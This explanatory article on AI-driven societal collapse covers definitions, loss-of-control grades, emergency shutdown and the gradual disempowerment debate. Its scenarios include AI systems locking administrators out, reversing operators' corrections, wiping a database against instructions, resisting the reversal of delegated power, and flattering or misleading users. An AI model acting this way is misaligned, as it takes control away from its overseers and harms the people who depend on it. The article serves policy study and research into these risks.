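# Societal collapse from advanced AI and whether emergency shutdown could prevent it

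## What collapse short of extinction and containment mean

Societal collapse from advanced AI is a possible outcome in which AI does deep and lasting damage to a society's ability to keep order, supply food and power, care for the sick and govern itself. It is worse than everyday AI harms, such as fraud and bad advice, but stops short of human extinction. Researchers disagree about how it would happen and what to do about it. Some want governments to have the power and the means to switch off AI systems, data centers or networks in an emergency, while others would rather prepare societies to keep running when such systems fail. These disagreements are hard to settle partly because writers use the same words, especially "collapse" and "loss of control", for quite different events.

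### Collapse

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), wrote that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". By complexity he meant things like specialized occupations, central administration, trade, and the flow of information between a capital and its provinces. "Rapid" means within a few decades at most; he called slower or smaller losses decline. "Established" means that the society had held its level, or been building toward it, for more than one or two generations. He therefore excluded the end of the Carolingian Empire, which he saw as a failed attempt to build an empire. *The risk of climate ruin* gives both Tainter's definition and Jared Diamond's, which also counts a drastic fall in population as collapse.

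A population usually survives a collapse in Tainter's sense, though it is often smaller and poorer afterward. After the Third Dynasty of Ur fell, around 2000 BC, southern Mesopotamia lost 40 percent of its settlements and 77 percent of its settled area over roughly the next thousand years. Chinese unity broke down after invaders sacked the Western Chou capital in 771 BC. Regional states then fought one another for centuries, and Confucius wrote during that period.

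Tainter's definition of collapse has two awkward consequences when applied to AI. Suppose a country moves its hospitals and tax offices onto AI systems within ten years, then loses the systems and returns to the way it worked before. Tainter would not call that a collapse, because the lost level of complexity was never established. He would call it one if the country could not go back because the old staff and procedures were gone. The definition would also exclude a society that stayed as complex as ever while people lost their influence over it, which is the outcome the theory of gradual disempowerment describes.

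*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* (Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches, 2023) defines collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide essentials such as food, housing and security, rather than a loss of complexity. The decline must harm most of the population and be hard to reverse. A society has not collapsed if a more competent government could restore these services with the people and equipment at hand. This definition is more useful for AI, where the worry is a large, fast and lasting loss of essential services. The paper also distinguishes the collapse of particular societies from a "broken world", in which many societies collapse but some large ones remain, and from global collapse.

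Defining collapse means placing it on a scale that runs from disruption through catastrophe to extinction. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) count an event that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, even if some region escapes unharmed. An event that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage does not qualify, and they deliberately left the range between these thresholds vague. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster agency, call this the most widely used definition but describe its figures as relatively arbitrary. Other researchers set the threshold at the death of 10 percent of the world's population, about 800 million people today, or at 25 percent together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food.

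This scale measures catastrophe by deaths and damage in dollars but collapse by lost function, so a small country can collapse without causing anywhere near 10 million deaths. Researchers also class some outcomes short of extinction as existential. Sundaram and Mani include the irreversible collapse of society worldwide, which some people would survive.

### Severity and permanence

The severity of a harm doesn't determine how long it lasts. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed as many as 100 million people, or 5.4 percent of the world's population, by the highest estimate Sundaram and Mani cite. That is ten times the 2008 threshold. Yet the pandemic passed, and governments, farms and railways kept working.

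In the opposite case, a state might let an AI system decide pension and housing claims and dismiss its caseworkers. Payments would arrive on time and nobody would go hungry, but ten years later no official would understand the rules well enough to take the work back, and citizens could not get a bad decision changed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "slow capture" for such losses, in which dependence on AI grows across critical sectors over years while human skills and oversight decline.

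Many classifications of risk don't separate how severe a harm is from how long it lasts. Bostrom and Cirkovic, for example, rank risks by scope (how many people are affected) and intensity (how badly), but their "terminal" intensity covers both death and a permanent, drastic fall in the quality of life. The distinction matters for emergency planning because a severe but temporary harm calls for stockpiles and fast repair, while a mild but lasting one may never prompt anyone to declare an emergency.

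### Models, agents and data centers

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which developers adjust during training until the program does its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends the term "frontier AI" to the agents and robots that developers build on such models. An AI agent takes actions by itself, so it can buy a train ticket rather than just tell the user when the train leaves, as a chatbot would. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents, all with little or no human oversight.

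Most large models run in data centers, which are buildings full of servers with their own power supply, cooling and network connections. Training a model takes far more of this hardware than running it, and some rough arithmetic shows why. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Running the model takes about two per weight for every token it produces. Take a model with 100 billion weights and a training text of 10 trillion tokens:

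- Training needs 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 6 × 10²⁴ in all. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for this, and 10,000 such chips would need 17 days.
- Running needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, a fraction of a second's work for one chip. At two bytes per weight the model fills 200 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight chips.

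Even the largest models need only several servers per copy, although a company needs whole data centers to serve millions of users. Closing the site where a developer trained a model therefore does not stop copies elsewhere, and if the developer has published the weights for download (an "open-weight" model), it cannot recall them.

### Loss of control

AI could contribute to a collapse while people still controlled it, for instance if a hostile state used a model to attack hospitals. But much of the case for emergency powers rests on the risk of losing control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institution RAND, defines loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic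 consequences. This definition includes cases where people later regain control.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, compared several other definitions of loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, that includes products already on the market that disobey a user. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* included only cases with no clear path to regaining control, which excludes all such products. Stix and colleagues responded by dividing loss of control into grades.

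| Grade | Harm | Can people stop it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Below about $1.4 billion | Yes, at little or no cost | A coding agent wipes a company's database against instructions |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl |
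| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent | No | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more. The Apollo team adjusted that figure for inflation. To see what other researchers had in mind, the team reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Eight of these fell in the bounded grade, including two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure and a war. The other four ended in extinction, and none was small enough to count as deviation.

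The bounded grade is wide enough to include both a costly cyberattack and the ruin of a continent. Stix and colleagues convert damage in dollars, *D*, into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴). On that scale, the $1.4 billion line scores 62, and the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic treat as a global catastrophe scores 88.

The method also has a weakness, because the team used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, meaning how hard a harm is to stop once it has begun. They had planned to score the two separately but lacked the data. Their chart therefore cannot show a harm that is severe but brief, or mild but permanent. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, although they warn that loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say when it occurred.

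Gruetzemacher starts from the definition of loss of control in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". A government needs a response plan for the extremely costly cases. Such a plan would come too late if regaining control were impossible, so the useful work there is to change conditions beforehand so that control could be regained, even if doing so were still extremely costly.

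He then divides the extremely costly cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. He recommends responding with increasingly harsh measures, each kept in force until someone verifies that the threat is gone. In an accidental case, no system intends to work against people. Many agents may interact faster than people can follow, or a society may have become too dependent on them to switch them off. For these cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cutoffs with a quick reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. He classes both kinds of response by how much infrastructure they interrupt. Class 0 affects at most a single data center, and Class 1 restricts networks or whole regions of cloud computing. Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, harming perhaps billions of people.

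The two schemes do not line up exactly. Gruetzemacher notes that an impossible case need not bring extinction or even catastrophe; it could leave people alive but permanently marginal. This outcome is hard to place among the Apollo grades because it cannot be contained but is not maximally severe. It still counts as collapse short of extinction, at least where people permanently lose essential services or influence over the state. So do the extremely costly cases and the upper part of the bounded grade. Deviation matters here only as a possible early warning, and extinction is a separate subject.

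### Prevention, containment and resilience

Suppose an electricity company lets AI agents decide, minute by minute, which power plants in a region run and which lines carry the load. After a software update, the agents start disconnecting lines the region needs and reversing the operators' corrections.

Prevention means any step that would have kept this from starting. The company could have tested the update on a simulated grid, or barred the system from disconnecting a line without a person's approval. Stix and colleagues recommend this kind of limit, on the principle that a system should have only the permissions its task requires.

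Containment begins once the harm is under way. The operators revoke the agents' accounts or cut their link to the substations. If that fails, the authorities may order the data center running the agents to switch off. This is an emergency shutdown, the strongest form of containment, and a "kill switch" is a mechanism for doing it quickly. Somani and colleagues warn, however, that containment may not work if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system may start up again when the restrictions are lifted.

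Resilience is work people do before a failure so that they can cope with it and recover. For example, hospitals have generators and fuel, and the power company still employs engineers who can run the grid by telephone and restart it plant by plant.

If the company has dismissed those engineers, switching off the agents leaves nothing to balance the grid, so the shutdown itself causes a blackout. A society's dependence on AI is the degree to which such a shutdown would stop essential services. This dependence links containment to resilience. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. He uses "resilience" more broadly, however, to include security measures such as cryptographic locks on autonomous machines, which count as prevention because of when they take effect.

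### The competing views

Researchers who take collapse seriously expect it to happen in different ways. Some think people will gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces the human work these depend on. Others expect courts, agencies, elections and the press to continue to exist but stop doing their job, leaving nobody able to handle the next crisis. Still others fear a sudden infrastructure failure that spreads from one service to the next.

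One camp wants governments to gain the legal authority and technical means to shut AI systems down in an emergency. The other would focus on resilience instead, because it doubts that a shutdown would come in time, reach every copy of a system, or do less damage than the incident itself.

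## The view that people lose control gradually

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* makes the fullest case for gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence to AI. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues released the paper in January 2025 and later presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. It describes companies, governments and audiences that each choose AI because it works better or costs less than people, until people can no longer steer their society. Much earlier writing on AI risk had imagined a system that seizes power suddenly.

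### The argument

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by a career-advice organization, breaks the argument into six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve human interests fairly well, despite wars and pollution.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. Systems that rely on AI instead will serve people less well.
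4. AI will win many key roles, in part because it pursues the goals people give it more ruthlessly than a person would.
5. When one system drifts away from human interests, others become likelier to follow.
6. People could end up permanently disempowered and, in the extreme case, extinct.

This view rests mostly on the idea that societies serve people partly because they need them. A factory owner who treats workers badly enough loses them. A government that orders police to fire on a crowd needs officers who will do it, and one that wants more tax revenue has reason to keep its taxpayers healthy and educated. These checks exist without being written into law, so AI can remove them without any law being repealed. People would still have explicit controls, such as votes and consumer choice, but these would weaken too. Someone without wages has little to spend, and a newly elected minister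 can do little with a ministry whose systems no official understands.

A commenter on Kulveit's follow-up essay, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), objected that modern economies already support many people who do no paid work. Another replied that workers care about relatives who cannot work, and that societies have at times turned to eugenics or genocide against people they saw as a burden. Pensions also depend on a large population of workers who pay for them and expect to grow old, and that population would no longer exist if hardly anyone worked. Still, pensioners keep their benefits partly because they vote in large numbers, which is some evidence that voting can protect people whose labor isn't needed.

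*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) described a similar decline six years earlier and called it "going out with a whimper". Christiano observed that trial and error works for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages make a voter named Bob likelier to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether Bob *should* vote for her. He expected AI to widen the gap between these two kinds of goals, so that institutions would get better at hitting their targets than at serving the purpose behind them. Police forces, for example, would reduce complaints, but eventually by hiding their failures and intimidating citizens. For a while people would notice such problems and fix the targets. Later this would become too complex for human reasoning, and people would hand it over to AI as well.

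Christiano described what happens if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if each system follows its instructions, because whoever gives the instructions would still need fewer people.

### The economy

A company that replaces its bookkeepers with AI lowers its costs, and its competitors must do the same or lose customers. As this spreads to other occupations, wages make up less of national income and workers buy a smaller share of what the economy produces. Firms then have more reason to build data centers and power plants for one another, and less to build homes for people who cannot pay.

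People could start losing control before AI can do whole jobs alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If the person in such a team mostly approves what the assistant proposes, and the team still outsells its rivals, important work may gradually stop reflecting human values even though a person signs off on it.

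In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) doubts that people would lose their economic power. They would earn no wages, but they would own the companies and machines, and AI advisers could invest the proceeds for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, owners could copy them so cheaply that pay would fall to roughly the cost of the computing power, leaving the systems nothing to save. If the systems did earn more, governments could tax that income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

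Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that people would then depend more on the state. Shares are worth something only while the state enforces ownership, and a tax on AI helps citizens only if the government passes the money on. Someone writing on Kulveit's behalf gave the example of a pensioner, who may starve if he loses his pension, whereas a worker who loses her savings can earn more. Kulveit added that money can be collected in a person's name without that person having any say over it. The British tax office still collects revenue for His Majesty, but monarchs stopped deciding how to spend it centuries ago.

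Davidson's defense also covers only the owners of capital, whom he expects to be a small fraction of people. He agrees that economic power would become much more concentrated. People who live on wages today would lose their influence in his version too. He and Kulveit disagree about whether the owners would keep theirs.

### Culture

In the past, a belief that led its followers to stop farming or having children tended to die out with them. Davidson thinks one of the paper's best points is that once AI does the work, a society could adopt such a belief and still grow richer.

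AI would also produce more and more of what people read and watch. 80,000 Hours gives the example of media companies that use AI to make increasingly addictive entertainment, learn in the process how to change what people want, and end up able to sway elections.

Davidson replies that people would still choose what to consume. He argues that those exploited by AI would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit objects that this argument treats tastes as fixed when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes the demand for it. He adds that people can have influence without money, and gives the example of anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who earn very little. These accounts, he says, often influence right-wing debate in the United States, including the opinions of people more than ten million times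 richer.

A reader of the exchange offered a better reason for hope. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who mocked it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce. If groups that favor human control paid for only 1 percent of the content, it might still be about as entertaining as the rest, and people could pick the message they preferred. That works only if there is a limit to how engaging content can get. People would also have to come across both kinds of content, and a company that earns money from attention has no particular reason to show them both.

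### The state

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. The effect of needing fewer of them is easiest to see in a budget. Take an imaginary country of 10 million people, in which AI firms take over most of the work within fifteen years:

| | At the start | Fifteen years later |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5 million | 1 million |
| Taxes from workers, at $16,000 each | $80 billion | $16 billion |
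| Taxes from AI firms | $5 billion | $120 billion |
| Other revenue | $15 billion | $14 billion |
| Total revenue | $100 billion | $150 billion |
| Workers' share of revenue | 80 percent | 11 percent |

The government's revenue has now grown by half, and the increase alone could pay every resident $5,000 a year. But the government has less reason to listen to them. At the start, a year-long strike by a tenth of the workers would have cost it 8 percent of its revenue. Now, fifteen years later, the same strike would cost it 1 percent, while losing a single AI firm that pays $40 billion would cost it 27 percent. If the strikers want a law that would drive the firm abroad, the finance minister has a strong reason to refuse, and if voters replace the minister, the next one will have the same reason.

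Schools also become a worse investment for the state. Suppose it costs $150,000 to educate a child, and a graduate who works for 40 years pays $640,000 in taxes. If only one graduate in five finds work, the average tax paid per graduate drops to $128,000, which is less than the state spent.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a state like this to states that live on oil, such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, where governments have spent heavily on their citizens. These two monarchies may still be the better comparison, since their citizens are fairly well off but have little say in who governs them. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, though most Norwegian adults also kept working and paying taxes. Oil wealth seems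 to make it easier for a government to ignore its citizens, but doesn't force it to.

Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose influence over the state, but he does not see how its leaders could, since they would keep their legal powers and could use AI to advise them. Kulveit thinks someone can hold legal powers without making the decisions, and again cites the British monarchy, where officials do many things in the king's name that he does not decide. He expects government AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with people approving whatever the systems propose. If the systems instead obeyed the president personally, the country would have become a dictatorship, which he expects officials and citizens to resist.

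As one reader pointed out, the royal example is flawed because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later monarchs, having seen what happened to them, gave up most of their remaining power peacefully. British history therefore shows that a title can outlast the power that came with it, but not that rulers will give up that power without a fight.

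### How one loss leads to others

In the imaginary country, the AI firms can spend part of their profits on lobbying and the media. If the public comes to see human officials as slow and error-prone, parliament can let AI decide benefit claims without much protest. The contracts for that work make the firms richer, and the government now depends on the firms for its daily operations as well as its revenue.

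Writers disagree about where such a spiral would begin. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would begin in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. It cites social media as proof that this is already happening, and claims that recommendation algorithms have radicalized politics and shifted elections. That claim is too strong, since researchers still disagree about how much these algorithms change people's political views.

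Davidson asked why the three domains would not reinforce one another in people's favor, given that they serve people fairly well today. Voters with money could protect a free press, which would keep them informed enough to protect their money. One of the paper's co-authors replied that things could easily go the other way, especially if the idea of handing power to AI as fast as possible caught on. Feedback alone does not settle the question, because it strengthens a change in either direction. If the argument is right, the change will go against people because AI keeps reducing the need for human work and thought in all three domains at once.

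Kulveit also complains of a "shell game" among experts, in which each expects another field to provide the solution. An economist might assume that the state will redistribute income, while a political scientist assumes that people with independent incomes will hold the state accountable. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but the reasoning is circular because each depends on the other.

### Why no AI needs to seek power

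David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper "Gradual Disempowerment", argued in an interview recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control even if every AI does exactly what they tell it to. Many other accounts of AI catastrophe involve a system that seeks power and deceives people to get it. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a financial firm beats its rivals with AI trading and politicians win elections with AI advisers. None of them feels disempowered, because they are succeeding, and others copy them. Later a company's board overrules its AI, which had the better strategy, and the share price plummets. The directors learn to stop interfering, and at no point has the AI disobeyed anyone.

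Davidson's main objection is that obedient AI would warn people that they were losing control. If developers had solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably pursued what their users wanted, anyone could ask a truthful and very capable assistant where things were heading and have it act for them. He concludes that the convincing versions of the story either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

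The dispute is partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean roughly that a system does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such systems. He agrees that the problem disappears if "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, but that is a much harder standard to meet.

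Others doubted that good advice would be enough. One commenter asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the other side, imagined companies selling assistants that flatter their users, because users prefer them in the short run. Even a truthful assistant can only help people do what is in their power. It might correctly tell a bookkeeper that her profession will lose its influence because of automated accounting, but she cannot stop the trend by refusing to use the software.

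A co-author raised the further difficulty that the safest AI may perform much worse than the alternatives. A developer that knew how to build an aligned system could then still lose customers to a company selling a less aligned one. Davidson would count that as misalignment, which he already regards as dangerous. He also thinks this partial alignment may be temporary, because people could use millions of AI systems to research alignment. If those systems were aligned enough to make progress, each generation would help to improve the next.

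### Whether competition forces each step

The argument depends on competition being so strong that people keep handing over control even when they can see the danger. Davidson doubts this because so few people would have to agree to stop, perhaps dozens across a handful of leading countries and AI companies. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke a promise could lose the others' cooperation later. AI could also help them negotiate.

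The co-author answered that even parties who would all gain from a deal can fail to agree on how to split the gains. A leader might also accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterward. Once some leaders do this, more patient ones have to keep up or lose their position. Davidson, in his own attempt at the opposing case, adds that before two countries can rely on each other's AI to keep an agreement, each must inspect how the other built it, and neither wants to open its systems to a rival's inspectors.

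In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that people would fight back. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and picture a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. People respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, so protests, bans and political conflict could arrive long before AI has made anyone powerless.

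Christiano expected public campaigns for reform, most of them badly aimed, and thought some states might seriously slow AI down but would then fall behind economically and militarily. That is plausible if one country slows down alone, but less so if several large ones do it together, and nobody can yet say which would happen. Jedlička's criticism weakens any claim that the gradual loss of control is inevitable, but it does not show that the process is safe, since he expects serious conflict himself.

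### When gradual loss becomes a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence over the direction of civilization and have permanently lost any realistic means of getting it back. Under this definition, people could be numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered. Dependence on AI does not meet the definition by itself.

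After five years, the imaginary country could still take its benefits office back from AI, with some retraining and delay. After fifteen, turning against the AI firms would be ruinous because it would put 80 percent of the country's revenue at risk, but people could still choose to do it. Suppose that after thirty years machines also do the work of the police and the army, and no living official has ever decided a benefit claim. An elected government might then order that the work be taken back from AI and find that nobody is able to do it. On this view, that loss of control is the catastrophe, even if every citizen is still well fed.

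In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegating work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. He said the AIs would together be much more powerful than humans and could stop any attempt to reverse the delegation. AIs that did not want it reversed would be doing almost everything in the world.

Davidson also objected that a slow process leaves time to study the problem and respond, with better tools than anyone has now. That is true if people recognize the problem while they can still act. Christiano warned that there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer for a while, and the early signs would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

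A comfortable but powerless society has not collapsed under Steel and colleagues' definition, since it still supplies food, housing and security. It would collapse if the systems running it stopped supplying these and nobody could make them start again. Some people would not even call the comfortable version a loss. 80,000 Hours grants that benevolent AI rule could look like a utopia, and Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, given how selfish and incompetent people often are. The risk lies in handing over decisions irreversibly, because people could not correct the error if they had misjudged the AI or if it later changed.

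### What current figures show

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0 percent of US business establishments use AI and another 28.2 percent expect to within six months. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025 to cover any business function, so older figures are not comparable. The survey does not distinguish a shop that drafts its emails with a chatbot from a bank that lets AI agents approve loans, though only the bank has handed over decisions.

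US unemployment fell by a tenth of a point in November 2026, to a low 4.0 percent, although employers cut 6,000 jobs. The rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, so it could stay low or even fall if AI made human labor worthless and people gave up looking. The November figures don't show that this is happening, since retirement and lower immigration also shrink the labor force.

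Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes and jobs that companies don't refill, and it includes cuts that companies might have made anyway but blamed on AI. A separate monthly count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which Lichtenberg also cites, fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centers has added 319,000 jobs beyond the normal trend since 2022, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

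Goldman sees an effect on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the tech industry. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that in August Goldman called the impact "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October, however, a Goldman memo described it as spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

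These figures show that the US economy still needs human workers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it always will. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects that AI could displace one worker in 11, and he found that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If companies do that again, job losses from AI could stay small for years and then rise quickly in the next recession.

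Job figures don't measure influence either. Two better indicators would be the share of government revenue that comes from wages, as in the imaginary country, and the number of public services that officials could still run without AI. If most jobs consisted of approving decisions that AI had already made, a country could do badly on both indicators even though nearly everyone had a job.

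## The view that institutions fail and stop absorbing shocks

If a country's courts, agencies and press stopped doing their jobs, it could lose the ability to correct its mistakes even while nearly everyone was still in work. This might cause little visible damage for years, until an epidemic, a bank run or a disputed election, when nobody could process the claims, establish the facts or get the losing side to accept the result.

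### How an institution can fail with its doors open

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) distinguishes institutions from organizations. An organization is a particular court or newspaper, with its staff, budget and building. The institution is the shared norms that define what those people are there to do, such as judges giving reasons and newspapers printing corrections. If judges began signing rulings they had not read, the court would still open and might clear its cases faster. But it would no longer be doing what people go to court for, and a losing party who knew this would have less reason to obey.

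Hartzog and Silbey, both law professors at Boston University, argue that AI wears down institutional norms even when people use it as intended. They say it takes over the tasks through which staff become skilled, removes the moments when someone might object, and isolates people from one another. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". The claim about isolation is the hardest to test, since Americans were leaving clubs, unions and churches decades before chatbots became common. The other two claims concern things people can observe in an office.

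### Too many filings

Public bodies that must answer everyone who writes to them have long relied on the effort of writing to limit what they receive. AI removes most of that effort for the sender but not for the person who has to check the result. In June 2025, judges at the High Court in London described a claim for £89 million against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself, partly with AI tools, and his solicitor had not checked it. In January 2026, the developers of curl, a free program that moves data on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws because machine-written reports of imaginary flaws were using up their time. That reduced the load but also gave people less reason to look for real flaws.

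Neither case shows a court system breaking down, but one could become fragile without anybody noticing. Suppose a tribunal can decide 10,000 benefit appeals a year and receives 9,000. A flood then destroys thousands of homes and produces 3,000 extra appeals. With room for 1,000 more cases a year, the tribunal clears the extra ones in three years.

Now suppose AI makes appeals easier to write and the usual number rises by ten percent, to 9,900. The tribunal still decides every case on time, so its annual report shows no problem. But it has room for only 100 more cases a year, so the same flood would leave a backlog for 30 years, ten times as long as before.

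### Staff who can no longer do the work

Hartzog and Silbey argue that delegating work to AI harms institutions even when the system is right, because staff get less practice and have less to teach their successors. When the system is wrong, staff must spend time finding and repairing its errors, or the errors spread to other people.

A Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025, suggests that skills might fade quickly without practice. Four medical centers introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy. In examinations done without the system, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 percent afterward. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain part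 of the drop. If the system did cause it, experienced specialists lost some of their skill within months, and the hospitals would have noticed only when the system was off.

Hartzog and Silbey also say that AI "can only look backwards" because it depends on the data its developers gave it. This part of their argument is weak because many assistants now search the web, so a clerk can use one to find a ruling from last week. The more serious problem is that an agency handing all its routine cases to AI may have excellent supervisors for ten years and then be unable to replace them, since senior officials start out as junior ones.

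### No shared evidence

Courts, elections and newspapers can settle disputes only if people broadly agree on what counts as evidence. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball or sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. The remarks were so out of place that users noticed at once, so the episode is a poor example of successful manipulation, but it shows that one change at one company can alter what a great many people read on the same day.

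Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether the truth has an advantage in such conversations. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy trusted AI more afterward. But later corrections reversed the effect on belief, and instructing a model to use accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. So the damage depends heavily on what developers allow, which gives a few companies control over the public's shared evidence.

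### Decisions that nobody can answer for

A citizen can challenge an official's decision if the official has to give reasons. Hartzog and Silbey argue that when an agency lets AI decide, it hands moral choices to the system's developers, who don't know the case and owe the citizen no explanation.

ProPublica reported a case of this kind in June 2025. An engineer at DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to pick out contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool read only the first few pages of each contract. It valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told reporters that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. If officials justify cancelling a contract by citing the tool, the supplier has nobody to argue with.

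Hartzog and Silbey also cite an older Dutch scandal, in which officials using an automated system falsely accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. Software was only part of the cause. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's childcare support over a small error, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading for years. The software helped officials apply this harsh rule to more families.

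### The case that AI strengthens institutions

Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* summarizes a reply to Hartzog and Silbey by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. He says they compare AI with courts and universities as these ought to work. Real ones are often slow, expensive and closed to people without money. For a tenant who faces eviction and cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to a chatbot is no legal help.

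The same point applies to the tribunal. If AI summaries of the files let its judges decide 12,000 appeals a year instead of 10,000, the tribunal could take in 9,900 ordinary appeals a year and still clear the flood cases in less than two years. AI can also help restore a shared understanding of the facts. Across nine trials, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a large effect for a single conversation.

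Hartzog and Silbey grant that useful applications exist but doubt that people under pressure to save time and money will keep to them. The Veterans Affairs tool supports that doubt. But a counterexample in their own article shows that an institution's staff can foresee a bad bargain and refuse it. When companies offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that they train students on them, law schools built free public databases instead.

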